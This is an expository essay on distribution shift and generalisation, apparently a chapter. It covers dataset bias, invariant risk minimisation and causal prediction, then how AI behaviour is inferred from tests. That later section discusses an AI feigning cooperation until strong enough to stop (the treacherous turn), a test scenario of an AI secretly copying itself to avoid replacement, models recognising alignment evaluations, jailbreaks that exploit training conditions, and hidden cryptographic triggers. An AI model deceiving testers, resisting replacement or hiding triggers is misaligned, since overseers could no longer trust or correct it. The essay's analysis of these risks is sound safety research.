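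The trends in the capability measures also broke, but earlier. Epoch AI compared trend curves by how well they predicted held-out data, and found that progress on three of four measures had sped up around when models began to reason at length before answering. On the fourth, a single straight line fitted best. That measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who had only OpenAI's loss record would have seen almost no progress since GPT-4, even though progress on the other three measures accelerated in those years.

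## 2011 to 2026: the search for regularities that hold across environments

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not which patterns it relies on. Two classifiers can score equally well on photographs of cows and camels even if one has learned the animals' shapes and the other has learned that cows stand on grass and camels on sand. The second classifier relies on the landscape as a shortcut and will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

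### Telling datasets and hospitals apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 collections a photograph came from. Researchers used these collections to train and compare programs for recognising objects. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of the collections were supposed to represent the visual world in general, but if they had, their pictures would have been much harder to tell apart. Torralba and Efros also found that adding training pictures from other collections often made a program less accurate on new pictures from the original collection, although more examples usually help.

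*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with modern neural networks and three of the largest and most varied collections available. A network identified the source collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with the third that guessing would have got right. Networks had become better at finding whatever bias remained in the collections, even if there was less of it.

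Recognising the source of a picture is harmful only when the source also predicts the answer. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied such a case, training neural networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's hospitals. A separate network could tell Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays apart more than 99.9% of the time.

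The researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 50%. On the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would score 86.1%. A network trained on both sets scored 93.1% on new X-rays from the same two places, but 81.5% on X-rays from Indiana.

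To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets from the same two institutions and varied only those rates. When the rates were equal, the networks did about equally well at all three institutions. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the networks improved on new X-rays from those two but not at Indiana. The difference in rates had created a shortcut in the combined data that neither institution's X-rays contained alone, even though collecting data from a second institution is usually good advice.

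### Hiding the environment

One remedy is to remove information about the hospital from what the network uses to make predictions. In a popular version, one network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers from which to predict the answer, while a second network is trained to identify the environment from that representation. The first network is trained until the second does no better than chance. The method comes from the three-term bound of Ben-David and colleagues and reduces two of its terms, the training error and the distance between the two distributions.

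It can also increase the remaining term, the lowest joint error of any single rule. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave an example that can be restated with houses along a road that crosses a river. The surveyor's training houses are on the west bank, between 0.5 and 1.5 kilometres from the water, and her deployment houses are at the same distances on the east bank. On both banks, houses within a kilometre of the river are damp and the rest are dry. Suppose she records how far each house is from the western end of its own stretch of road. These positions run from 0 to 1 kilometre on both banks, so the two distributions match. But a house at 0.8 kilometres is 0.7 kilometres from the river on the west bank, where it is damp, and 1.3 kilometres from it on the east bank, where it is dry. The same reversal happens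 at every position, so a rule that makes no mistakes in training is wrong about every deployment house.

If she had recorded the distance from the river, the distributions would have matched just as well and the rule would have been right about every house. She can't tell which representation to use without some answers from the east bank or some idea of what makes houses damp.

Matching also causes errors when the answers occur at different rates across environments. If a representation has the same distribution at Mount Sinai and the NIH, any network that uses it must predict pneumonia equally often at both. The true rates are 34.2% and 1.2%, so the network's error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 33 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general bound, which also covers representations that match only approximately.

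They then trained networks to read digits, using two collections of handwriting and one of house numbers from street photographs. These collections contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four pairings they tried, accuracy on the deployment collection rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds of training and then gradually declined. Accuracy on the training collection kept improving, so someone relying on it alone would have continued training for far too long.

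### Why a causal relation should last

Another approach lets the inputs differ between environments and looks for a stable relation between the inputs and the answer. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, based such a method on the idea that an effect keeps responding to its causes in the same way when other parts of the system change. Suppose rain raises a river, and the river's level moves a gauge. If the climate becomes wetter, or somebody jams the gauge, the river still responds to a given amount of rain as before. But jamming the gauge changes the relation between its reading and the river's level, because the gauge then shows the same figure at every level.

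Once we account for all the direct causes of the answer, changes elsewhere in the system don't affect how the answer depends on those causes. Economists called this property "autonomy" in the 1940s. It can fail if we omit a direct cause, such as melting snow, or replace it with something further back in the causal chain. It also fails if someone interferes with the answer itself, for instance by building a dam.

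Peters and colleagues used this property in reverse, to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every possible set of inputs to see whether the relation between that set and the answer is the same in all the environments. It selects as causes only the inputs that belong to every set that passes. If each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable set, the full set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, it contains every input the method selects. The chance of selecting anything that is not a direct cause is therefore at most 5%, provided that the assumptions hold and the data include all the direct causes.

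One of their examples comes from experiments in which biologists disabled yeast genes. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the altered cells than in normal ones, although the biologists had not altered that gene itself. After allowing for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the researchers found no significant difference. The activity of YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity, but the test alone doesn't establish this, because a relation can be stable without being causal. In the mushroom picker's case, for example, gills can reliably indicate poison without causing it if the species determines both.

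The method is conservative when the data provide little evidence. If all the environments are alike, every set of inputs passes, including the empty set, and the method identifies no causes. It is also slow, because each additional input doubles the number of sets to test, and twenty inputs give more than a million. Photographs have many thousands of pixels, and the pixels are not causes of what kind of animal is shown.

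### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks, which can construct their own features from pixels. They objected to the habit of shuffling data from different sources before training. For example, the original NIST collection of handwritten digits kept different groups of writers apart, but the standard version, MNIST, mixes them. Shuffling makes the training and test sets alike, but it also discards the evidence about which patterns vary between writers.

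Their simplest example has the same structure as the river. The river's level is the rainfall plus a random disturbance, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The gauge shows the level plus an error with a variance of 1. The best formulas for predicting the level from both are approximately

first environment: 0.09 × rain + 0.91 × gauge

second environment: 0.05 × rain + 0.95 × gauge

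The best formula that uses only rain is 1 × rain in both environments. It is the only one of these formulas that would still work if the gauge jammed. The others change between environments, which is a clue that they might fail. But the stable formula is much less accurate while the gauge works. Its average squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, whereas the formulas that use the gauge have errors below 1.

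Invariant risk minimisation looks for features Φ, and a rule w for turning features into predictions, that solve this problem:

minimise the sum of Rₑ(w, Φ) over the training environments,

where w must also be the best rule for those features in each environment separately

Rₑ is the average error in environment *e*. Colour-like features fail the second condition because the best way to use them differs between environments. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimised

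the sum of [Rₑ + k × (slopeₑ)²]

The slope is the rate at which the error in *e* would change if someone scaled all the network's predictions slightly up or down. Suppose a network is 85% confident in a sign that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Its error would fall with more confidence in the first environment and less in the second, so neither slope is zero, and a large k penalizes the network for relying on that sign.

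They tested the method on coloured digits, in a set-up almost the same as the mushroom picker's. A network had to classify handwritten digits as below five or not. The researchers reversed a quarter of the correct answers at random, so a digit's shape could predict the answer at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour predicted the answer 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

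| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied on colour and did much worse than chance when the relationship between colour and label reversed. The new method achieved most of the accuracy a network could reach without colour information, even though no one had specified that colour was the problem.

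Invariant risk minimization needed its settings tuned. According to *Fishr* (2021), the published settings came from 50 random trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on other coloured digits and found that it did no better than ordinary training. In one version of these digits, each label's two colours appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles of colour and shape, so that colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one, and the method's failures were easier to see in that version.

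### Blends that look stable

Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that their method works for linear features if the training environments are varied enough, but the proof required more environments as the number of inputs grew. They hoped two environments would often be enough in practice. They had no proof for the nonlinear features that neural networks learn.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed how the method can fail when it is trained on few environments. Suppose edible mushrooms are redder than poisonous ones by 3 units on average in one wood and by 1 unit in another, and taller by 1 unit in the first wood and 3 units in the second. Neither difference is stable, but redness plus height averages 4 units higher for edible mushrooms in both woods. If the features vary randomly to the same extent in both, this sum has the same relation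 to edibility in each and passes the method's test for invariance. In a later wood, edible mushrooms might be less red by 3 units and shorter by 1 unit, and a classifier relying on the sum would then tend to label poisonous mushrooms edible and edible ones poisonous.

A third training wood with differences of 2 and 5 would expose the sum, which would be 7 there. It would also expose every other blend of the two features, since only zero weights for redness and height give the same total in all three woods. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that, in their linear model, the method finds the stable predictor if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some blend passes the test and lowers the training error when added to the stable features, so the method selects it. A photograph may have thousands of unstable features, and few researchers have data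 from thousands of environments, such as hospitals.

For nonlinear features, the paper constructs a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs like those in the training environments and all features on other inputs. It differs from the ideal predictor on so little of the training data that detecting the difference would take an impractical number of examples. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the unstable features' relationship to the label reverses there, it is nearly always wrong. This is the grue problem at the level of environments. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the penalised objective, but not that a network would learn it, which depends on the network's inductive bias.

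In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who had proposed invariant risk minimisation, compared it and other specialised methods with ordinary training on pooled data. They used seven collections of pictures, each with several environments, and held out one environment at a time for testing. They used the same kind of network for every method and allowed the same amount of tuning. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

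The coloured digits were one of the seven collections. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both averaged about 52% over the three possible held-out environments. When they chose settings by results in the held-out environment itself, invariant risk minimisation reached about 68% and ordinary training about 58%. Invariant risk minimisation could find the stable pattern, but only with settings that could not be identified by accuracy in the training environments. A user who cannot check answers in deployment has to choose settings the first way, which gave about 52%.

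### Predicting from causes alone

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the causal idea more directly in 2024. They took 16 prediction tasks from subjects such as health, employment and education, each with data from more than one environment. They sorted the inputs by hand according to whether they plausibly caused the outcome, and trained models on different groups of inputs. In every task, models that used all the inputs were more accurate than models that used only causes, in both familiar and new environments. The models that used only causes also lost at least as much accuracy when applied to a new environment.

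*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same grouping of inputs on fewer benchmarks, including predicting who receives food stamps in different states. The table gives average accuracy for boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, and for invariant risk minimisation.

| Inputs | Boosted trees, familiar environments | Boosted trees, new environments | Invariant risk minimisation, familiar | Invariant risk minimisation, new |
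|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear causes only | 81.2% | 69.9% | 67.9% | 61.2% |
| Clear and arguable causes | 84.8% | 76.7% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| All inputs | 85.2% | 77.0% | 71.2% | 64.9% |

These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, which puts a method that needs careful tuning at a disadvantage. The results for boosted trees are more informative. Nearly all their gain in new environments came from adding arguable causes, and the remaining inputs added only 0.3 points. Those inputs reduced an ordinary neural network's accuracy in new environments by about half a point. So the narrow group may have done badly mainly because it left out real causes, and the guarantee of Peters and colleagues does not cover an incomplete set of causes.

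The river example gives another reason why using every input might help. A gauge that is slightly out of adjustment is still much more useful than rainfall alone. Dropping it makes sense only if it is expected to fail badly, and ordinary differences between states or hospitals may seldom be that severe. The shift in the coloured digits, where a 90% pattern becomes a 10% pattern, is much harsher. Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore good evidence about moving a model from one state to another, but weaker evidence about settings where somebody is trying to defeat the model.

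### When a hidden cause shifts

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training to hidden confounders, which are factors that affect both the inputs and the answer but are missing from the data. In the food stamp data, for instance, a state's economic policies may influence both household incomes and who receives help. When a hidden confounder changes between environments, the relation between the recorded inputs and the answer can change too, even though every causal mechanism stays the same.

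Pooling data from different environments can reverse a relationship that holds within each one, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In a hypothetical example, farmers in a region with rich soil use 1, 2 or 3 bags of fertiliser on a field and harvest 11, 12 or 13 tonnes, respectively. Farmers in a region with poor soil use 6, 7 or 8 bags and harvest 6, 7 or 8 tonnes. Another bag adds a tonne in both regions, but a learner who fits a straight line to the pooled data will conclude that it reduces the harvest by about 0.8 tonnes, because the fields with the most fertiliser have the worst soil. In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that invariant risk minimisation and two other specialised methods made a similar mistake to ordinary regression.

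No single formula that turns bags into tonnes is right in both regions, so searching for one is the wrong strategy. The learner needs a different formula for each region. In a new region she has no harvests from which to work one out, but she may know how much fertiliser farmers there use. If m is a region's average number of bags, then

harvest = (14 − m) + (bags − m)

fits every field in both regions. The average gives her indirect information about the soil. Reddy and colleagues obtained a similar improvement in their simulation by adding summaries of each environment's inputs, and a larger one by adding a variable that the hidden confounder influenced. Such a variable need not cause the answer, which would explain why discarding everything except causes can reduce accuracy.

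Their general argument is less secure than the simulation. They try to prove that, under hidden confounding, a predictor should learn as much as possible about the relation within each environment. The proof compares two changes. The first is the change in how much information the features give about the environment once we know the answer, and the second is the change in how much information the answer gives about the environment once we know the features. These changes are always equal, but the proof treats one as at least zero and the other as at most zero, so it covers only the case in which both are zero. Their measurements also have a problem, because they put the concept shift at about 2 units of information for seven of the eight data sets, but a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit.

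Even in the farm example, the formula for a third region relies on the regularity that average harvests always fall by a tonne for each extra bag of fertiliser used on average. Two regions can't establish this, since a straight line fits any two points. If farmers in the third region use little fertiliser because they can't afford it, the formula will predict harvests as high as if their soil were rich.

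### From observed environments to the next one

Suppose the mushroom picker now visits ten woods with the expert and finds that judging by gills is right 80% of the time in every wood, while the accuracy of judging by colour varies from 10% to 90%. She has a much better reason to prefer gills than she had after one wood. But she is still inferring that gills will work in the eleventh wood from their success in the first ten, which is the straight rule applied to woods instead of mushrooms.

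The record is also short, because each wood counts only once however many mushrooms she examines there. If the woods were independent draws from one unchanging distribution, ten successes in ten would let her conclude with 95% confidence only that gills fail in fewer than 26% of woods. To bring that figure below 1%, she would need 299 woods without a failure. This calculation also relies on the i.i.d. assumption, now applied to environments, whose distribution can shift too, for example if the next wood is on another continent.

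Spelda and Stritecky make the same criticism of invariant risk minimisation. Its users assume that differences among future environments will stay within the range they have already seen, but a pattern that has survived so far may depend on a condition that was the same in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that stable patterns tend to be causal. Spelda and Stritecky reply that Hume had already ruled out this defence, because we learn from experience that a cause will keep having the same effect.

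That reply is correct as an answer to a sceptic, but it understates what causal knowledge adds for someone who already accepts induction. A person who understands how rain, river and gauge are connected knows that a new dam would matter and a new coat of paint on the gauge would not, even if neither has happened before. She can check for dams, whereas someone with only a list of ten rivers where the prediction worked doesn't know what to look for.

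She also has to decide what counts as an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting one collection at random produces environments that are all alike, so every pattern holds across them. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can introduce new shortcuts or destroy the stable relation. The picker has sorted her records by wood, but if she made all ten visits in the same wet October, and gills are a reliable sign only in wet weather, she has in effect seen one environment.

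## 2015 to 2026: judging how AI systems will behave from how they behaved in tests

Developers test an AI system before they release it and use the results to predict how it will behave with real users. The mushroom picker makes the same kind of inference about the next wood, but the developers' inference is harder because their system may have more power in use than in the tests, and may be able to tell a test from real use.

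### Two barrels and a con man

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "context disaster" for a system that behaves well while it is weak and does harm once it is more capable. He compares the two stages to two barrels. Someone can use random samples from one barrel to predict, within a margin of error, what further draws from it will be like. Those samples give no guarantee about the other barrel, though they may be informative if the two are similar. Electrons before and after a given New Year's Day also come from two barrels in this sense, but nobody expects their mass to differ. Yudkowsky therefore needs particular reasons to expect AI systems to behave differently once they are more capable.

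One reason test behavior may not predict later behavior is that a more capable system has more options. Suppose developers build a system to produce smiles. While its abilities are limited, its best method is to make people happy, and it passes every test. With more advanced technology, it could fill the world with microscopic smiling faces instead. Let U(a) be how well an action a serves the system's goal, and V(a) how good it is for people. The tests measure V for whichever available action has the highest U. When new actions become available, a different one may have the highest U even though the goal hasn't changed, and nobody has measured V for that action.

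The other main reason is deception. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. If its goals differ from its developers' and it expects them to retrain it when they notice, behaving well in tests serves its goals. Yudkowsky compares this to a stranger who has promised to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you could repeatedly ask the stranger for a five-dollar bill and get one each time. The payments would be no evidence of whether the stranger is honest, because an honest person and a con man would both pay.

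Small payments do expose a careless con man. Suppose that of every 100 people who offer such deals, 90 are honest, seven are patient con men who would make every small payment, and three are con men who wouldn't pay even five dollars. The chance that the stranger is a con man is 10% before any payment and seven in 97, or about 7.2%, after the first. After a thousand payments it is still 7.2%, because everyone who made the first would have made the rest. Tests can lower the risk to the share of patient con men among those who pass, but they can't show what that share is.

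Danaher (2015), in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, objected to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Sceptical theists believe in a good God and say that apparently pointless evils, such as malaria, may serve purposes beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn raises a similar problem. If a dangerous AI would also behave well, it seems that no amount of evidence could rule out the danger, and an AI that people already use might be hiding its intentions now.

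Yudkowsky replied that the two suspicions are not equally well supported. People understand that a con man acts friendly because the fraud depends on it, but nobody can explain how malaria leads to something good. Distrusting a charming stranger before a ten-billion-dollar transaction does not make someone a sceptic about everything. The suspicion also applies only to evidence that a con man could easily produce, so his bank records or a recording of him talking to an accomplice would still be informative.

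This reply answers Danaher as long as the suspicion stays that specific. Someone who dismissed the bank records as a possible forgery, and then dismissed all later evidence the same way, would have the problem Danaher describes. The reply also does not establish how likely a given AI system is to have both a reason to deceive its testers and the ability to do it.

### The coin and the wall

A system can pass its tests and then pursue the wrong goal without deceiving anyone. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game called CoinRun, in an experiment that Plaut describes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. The player has to reach a coin by jumping over walls and gaps and avoiding enemies. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. By the end of training, the program collected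 the coin about 95% of the time.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program ran past or jumped over it and carried on to the wall at the right-hand end. It still cleared the gaps and avoided the enemies, so its skill had carried over to the new levels but the intended goal had not. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in deployment. It is more worrying than ordinary failure because the system can still pursue the wrong goal competently, whereas a program that had also lost its skill would have fallen into the first gap.

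Testing the agent on a few levels with the coin away from the wall would have shown whether it had learned to get the coin or to get to the wall. More tests on levels like those in training would not have helped, because both goals lead to the same behavior there.

"Goal" here summarises where the program went. Plaut prefers to define alignment by behaviour alone, as the match between what a system does and what its designers intended, because nobody can observe a system's true internal goal and it may not have one. The question is then whether good behaviour in one situation carries over to others. On this view, the con man's case also involves a distribution shift, from supervised situations to unsupervised ones. As far as Plaut knows, researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation only in video games, and nobody has studied it systematically in language models.

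### Safe or "saferous"

Ebtekar and colleagues state the problem in general terms. For any condition E that holds throughout training but not in deployment, they call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. The definition works like that of "grue", with a condition instead of a date. Developers who reward a model for safe responses in training also unintentionally reward it for saferous ones, because the two are identical there. In CoinRun, E is the condition that the coin is at the right-hand end.

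Some people look for such conditions on purpose. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most jailbreaks can be seen as ways of making some E false. For example, if developers taught a model to refuse dangerous requests only when they were written in plain English, a request written in code might get through.

They also propose diagnosing a system's misgeneralisation by asking whether the ideal mixture of all programs would have made the same mistake. If it would have avoided the mistake, a better learning method might too. If not, the method isn't at fault, and people should supply whatever information makes the right answer seem obvious to them. A learner that had only CoinRun's pictures and rewards could not have known that the goal was to reach the coin, but one that had also read about video games might well have guessed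 it.

The definition of "saferous" shows that safe training data are compatible with a dangerous system, but not that such a system is a likely result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the likelihood for systems that only make predictions. Its central result has the form

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When all possible predictors are sorted into bands with similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000, even though the dangerous predictors fit the data about as well as the others in their band.

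The shares depend on how much weight each predictor has before training, so the argument has to start from an inductive bias. It also works only if C is modest. If training favoured some trait that dangerous predictors tend to share, C could be large and the bound would guarantee very little.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), a Scientific American article summarising a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*, he calls alignment "a fool's errand". Arvan argues that a language model could learn any of infinitely many functions, and that tests cover only a tiny part of the situations it might meet. For example, it could learn to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026,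 and lie from then on. Both functions fit the same data until that moment, so Arvan concludes that no research could find out which one a model has learned until it was too late.

That date has passed uneventfully, which eliminates one function and leaves all those with later dates. Similarly, a bridge's inspection reports fit both "it carries traffic" and "it carries traffic until next New Year's Day and then collapses", and a colleague's 30 years of honesty are consistent with the colleague starting to steal tomorrow. If the number of functions that fit the data were enough to make testing worthless, nobody could rely on bridges or colleagues either.

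Arvan's own remedy would fail for the same reason. He thinks people can get AI to behave adequately only in the way they get one another to, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works comes from its past use on human beings, not AI systems, and it also fits the hypothesis that people will respond to deterrence only until 2030.

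The infinite number of possible functions therefore shows only that tests can't *prove* a system safe, which Hume could have said about any prediction. How worried to be depends on how probable the bad functions are, which their number doesn't determine. Arvan also has a better argument, which is that no language model has ever had power over humanity, so researchers can test only simulations of that situation. This argument identifies a specific difference between the tests and the case that matters, and gives a reason to think the difference is relevant.

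Engineers decide whether a bridge can carry a freight train by calculating from what they know about steel and the design, not by looking at years of cars crossing it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power argue that their systems are safe. They build to a precise specification, work backwards from each possible failure to its causes, and add backup systems and physical barriers. The same inputs produce the same outputs, and the argument stays valid until somebody changes the design.

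Little of this is available for a large AI model. Developers train it instead of specifying its behaviour, and find out afterwards what it can do. A business that builds on another company's model may not even hear when that company changes it. The objection that Arvan's argument proves too much is correct, but it does not show that we can trust an AI system on the same grounds as a bridge, because much of the evidence for trusting a bridge does not come from observing it.

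### Conditions that tests seldom meet

Even without deceit or new powers, a test may simply never include the condition under which a system fails. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how easily this happens when testers see only a system's inputs and outputs. If a random test input meets the condition with probability ε, the chance that it turns up at least once in m tests is

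1 − (1 − ε)^m

If a condition occurs once in 100,000 inputs, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of including it. For a condition that occurs with frequency ε, testers need at least ln(1/η)/ε inputs to keep the probability of missing it at or below η. A 95% chance of including the once-in-100,000 condition therefore requires about 300,000 inputs. A service with ten million requests a day would receive such an input about 100 times a day, even if the condition were no more common in use than in the tests.

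A situation that is rare in tests may be much more common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Suppose two cars are identical except that one always crashes in snow and the other never does, and that one test drive in 100,000 is snowy. After 10,000 drives, there is a 90% chance that the cars have identical records. If the owner drives only in snow, the risk of a crash is 100% with one car and zero with the other. Identical records lead to the same estimate for both cars, so the estimate must be wrong by an average of 50 percentage points across the two. Srivastava's general theorem gives a weaker bound, but still guarantees an average error of at least 23 points in this case.

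Testers can seek out any condition they think of, such as snow, so the arithmetic is discouraging only for conditions that nobody has thought of. Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier results. If the dangerous inputs are scattered at random, such a tester's chance of finding one in m attempts is still at most mε, which is again 10% in the example. Someone who deliberately hides a trigger can use cryptography so that no tester with a realistic amount of computing power could tell the model from a safe one.

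### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues in the other direction, against people who have decided that safety tests are close to worthless. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. Kaur says that inferring safety in deployment from such tests requires three things:

1. Statistical sufficiency: there are enough tests to distinguish a real difference from chance.
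2. Distributional validity: the test inputs represent those in deployment.
3. Structural generalisation: a model that passes has a property that extends beyond the particular tests, and has not just learned to pass them.

Kaur calculates when the first condition holds. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies has two possible values, one twice the other, and both seem equally likely before testing. Testers then try 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark. The table, calculated from Kaur's formulas, shows the probability after testing that the higher rate is the true one.

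| Higher rate | After no harmful replies | After one harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |

A clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate when a harm is common, but weak evidence when it is rare. In the first row, even one harmful reply is reassuring, because the higher rate would have produced about five. Raising the odds of the lower rate over the higher one tenfold takes 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is one in 100, and about 460,000 when it is one in 100,000. Kaur applied this standard to eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

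Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. If an expert team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same for a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the team would also break safe models nine times in ten, its failure wouldn't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. The success rate that red teams usually report therefore doesn't show how informative their results are.

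No number of prompts makes up for a failure of the second or third condition, as the CoinRun levels showed.

### Tests that differ from use

Test results from before an AI system's release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evaluation gap". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) examine one source of the gap in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. But developers then deploy the same model as an agent, with tools, memory and a stream of incoming information.

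In one of their examples, the question tells a model that it works at an AI company, that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, and that it can secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will do so. An agent in that position would never receive such a question. It would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival company and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement. It would also have to take a series of actions, whereas the questionnaire requires only a "yes" or a "no".

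Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion only if its answers correlate with how outgoing people are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that the makers of AI questionnaires have mostly assumed, rather than shown, that an AI system's answers correlate with its behavior. The two researchers call their evidence against this correlation preliminary, so the answers may predict behavior better than they expect.

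More realistic tests solve this problem only if the model mistakes them for real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The figure alone doesn't show that considering the possibility of a test changed the model's behaviour, but it does weaken the evidence from a good test record. If a model behaved well in all of 1,000 tests, and those tests represented deployment, testers could say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of cases. But if the model had suspected a test in 960 of them, and suspicion might affect its behaviour, only the other 40 would show how it acts when it suspects nothing. From those 40, testers could conclude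 with the same confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 7% of such cases. This assumes that the 40 are typical and that the model had no suspicions when it expressed none.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

Plaut accepts that developers can neither prevent distribution shift nor train a system that always generalises correctly. A robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty counter might find a vase in the way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so the robot could not find out by learning better from those data. He proposes that the robot should recognise the situation as unfamiliar, ask for help, and do something safe while it waits.

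Plaut and colleagues tried this in CoinRun by letting the program hand control to an expert player, aiming for a high score with few requests for help. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. The two best methods were simple. In one, the program asked for help when it gave no single move a high probability. In the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step, so the longer an attempt went on without success, the more likely it was to have received help by then. Asking at random works here because running to the wall only wastes time, but it would be useless if pursuing the wrong goal did immediate damage. Plaut calls the success moderate at best, and suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than they were built to find.

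The probability a language model gives its answer is some indication of whether the answer is right. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those trained for conversation were badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers didn't match how often answers with those probabilities were right. But right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

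Another experiment gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. When the models were told to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut notes that mentioning safety may have raised the safety score even without the option to quit.

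He has also helped to prove that asking for help can be enough in principle. Ordinary regret guarantees apply to learners that get repeated feedback and can recover from their mistakes. A learner that must choose once between two doors, one leading to reward forever and the other to none, has no safe way to begin if it can find out which is which only by trying. But if a mentor will show the learner what to do in unfamiliar situations, there is a method that makes both its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking shrink towards zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

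The proof assumes that the learner can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and that what it has learned carries over between similar situations. These assumptions are hard to meet in CoinRun, where moving the coin changes very little of the picture. The new levels are therefore close to the old ones by many natural measures, but the right action is different. Another theorem removes the mentor and lets the learner decline to act, but it assumes that the consequences of acting change gradually as situations become less familiar, and that the situations are i.i.d.

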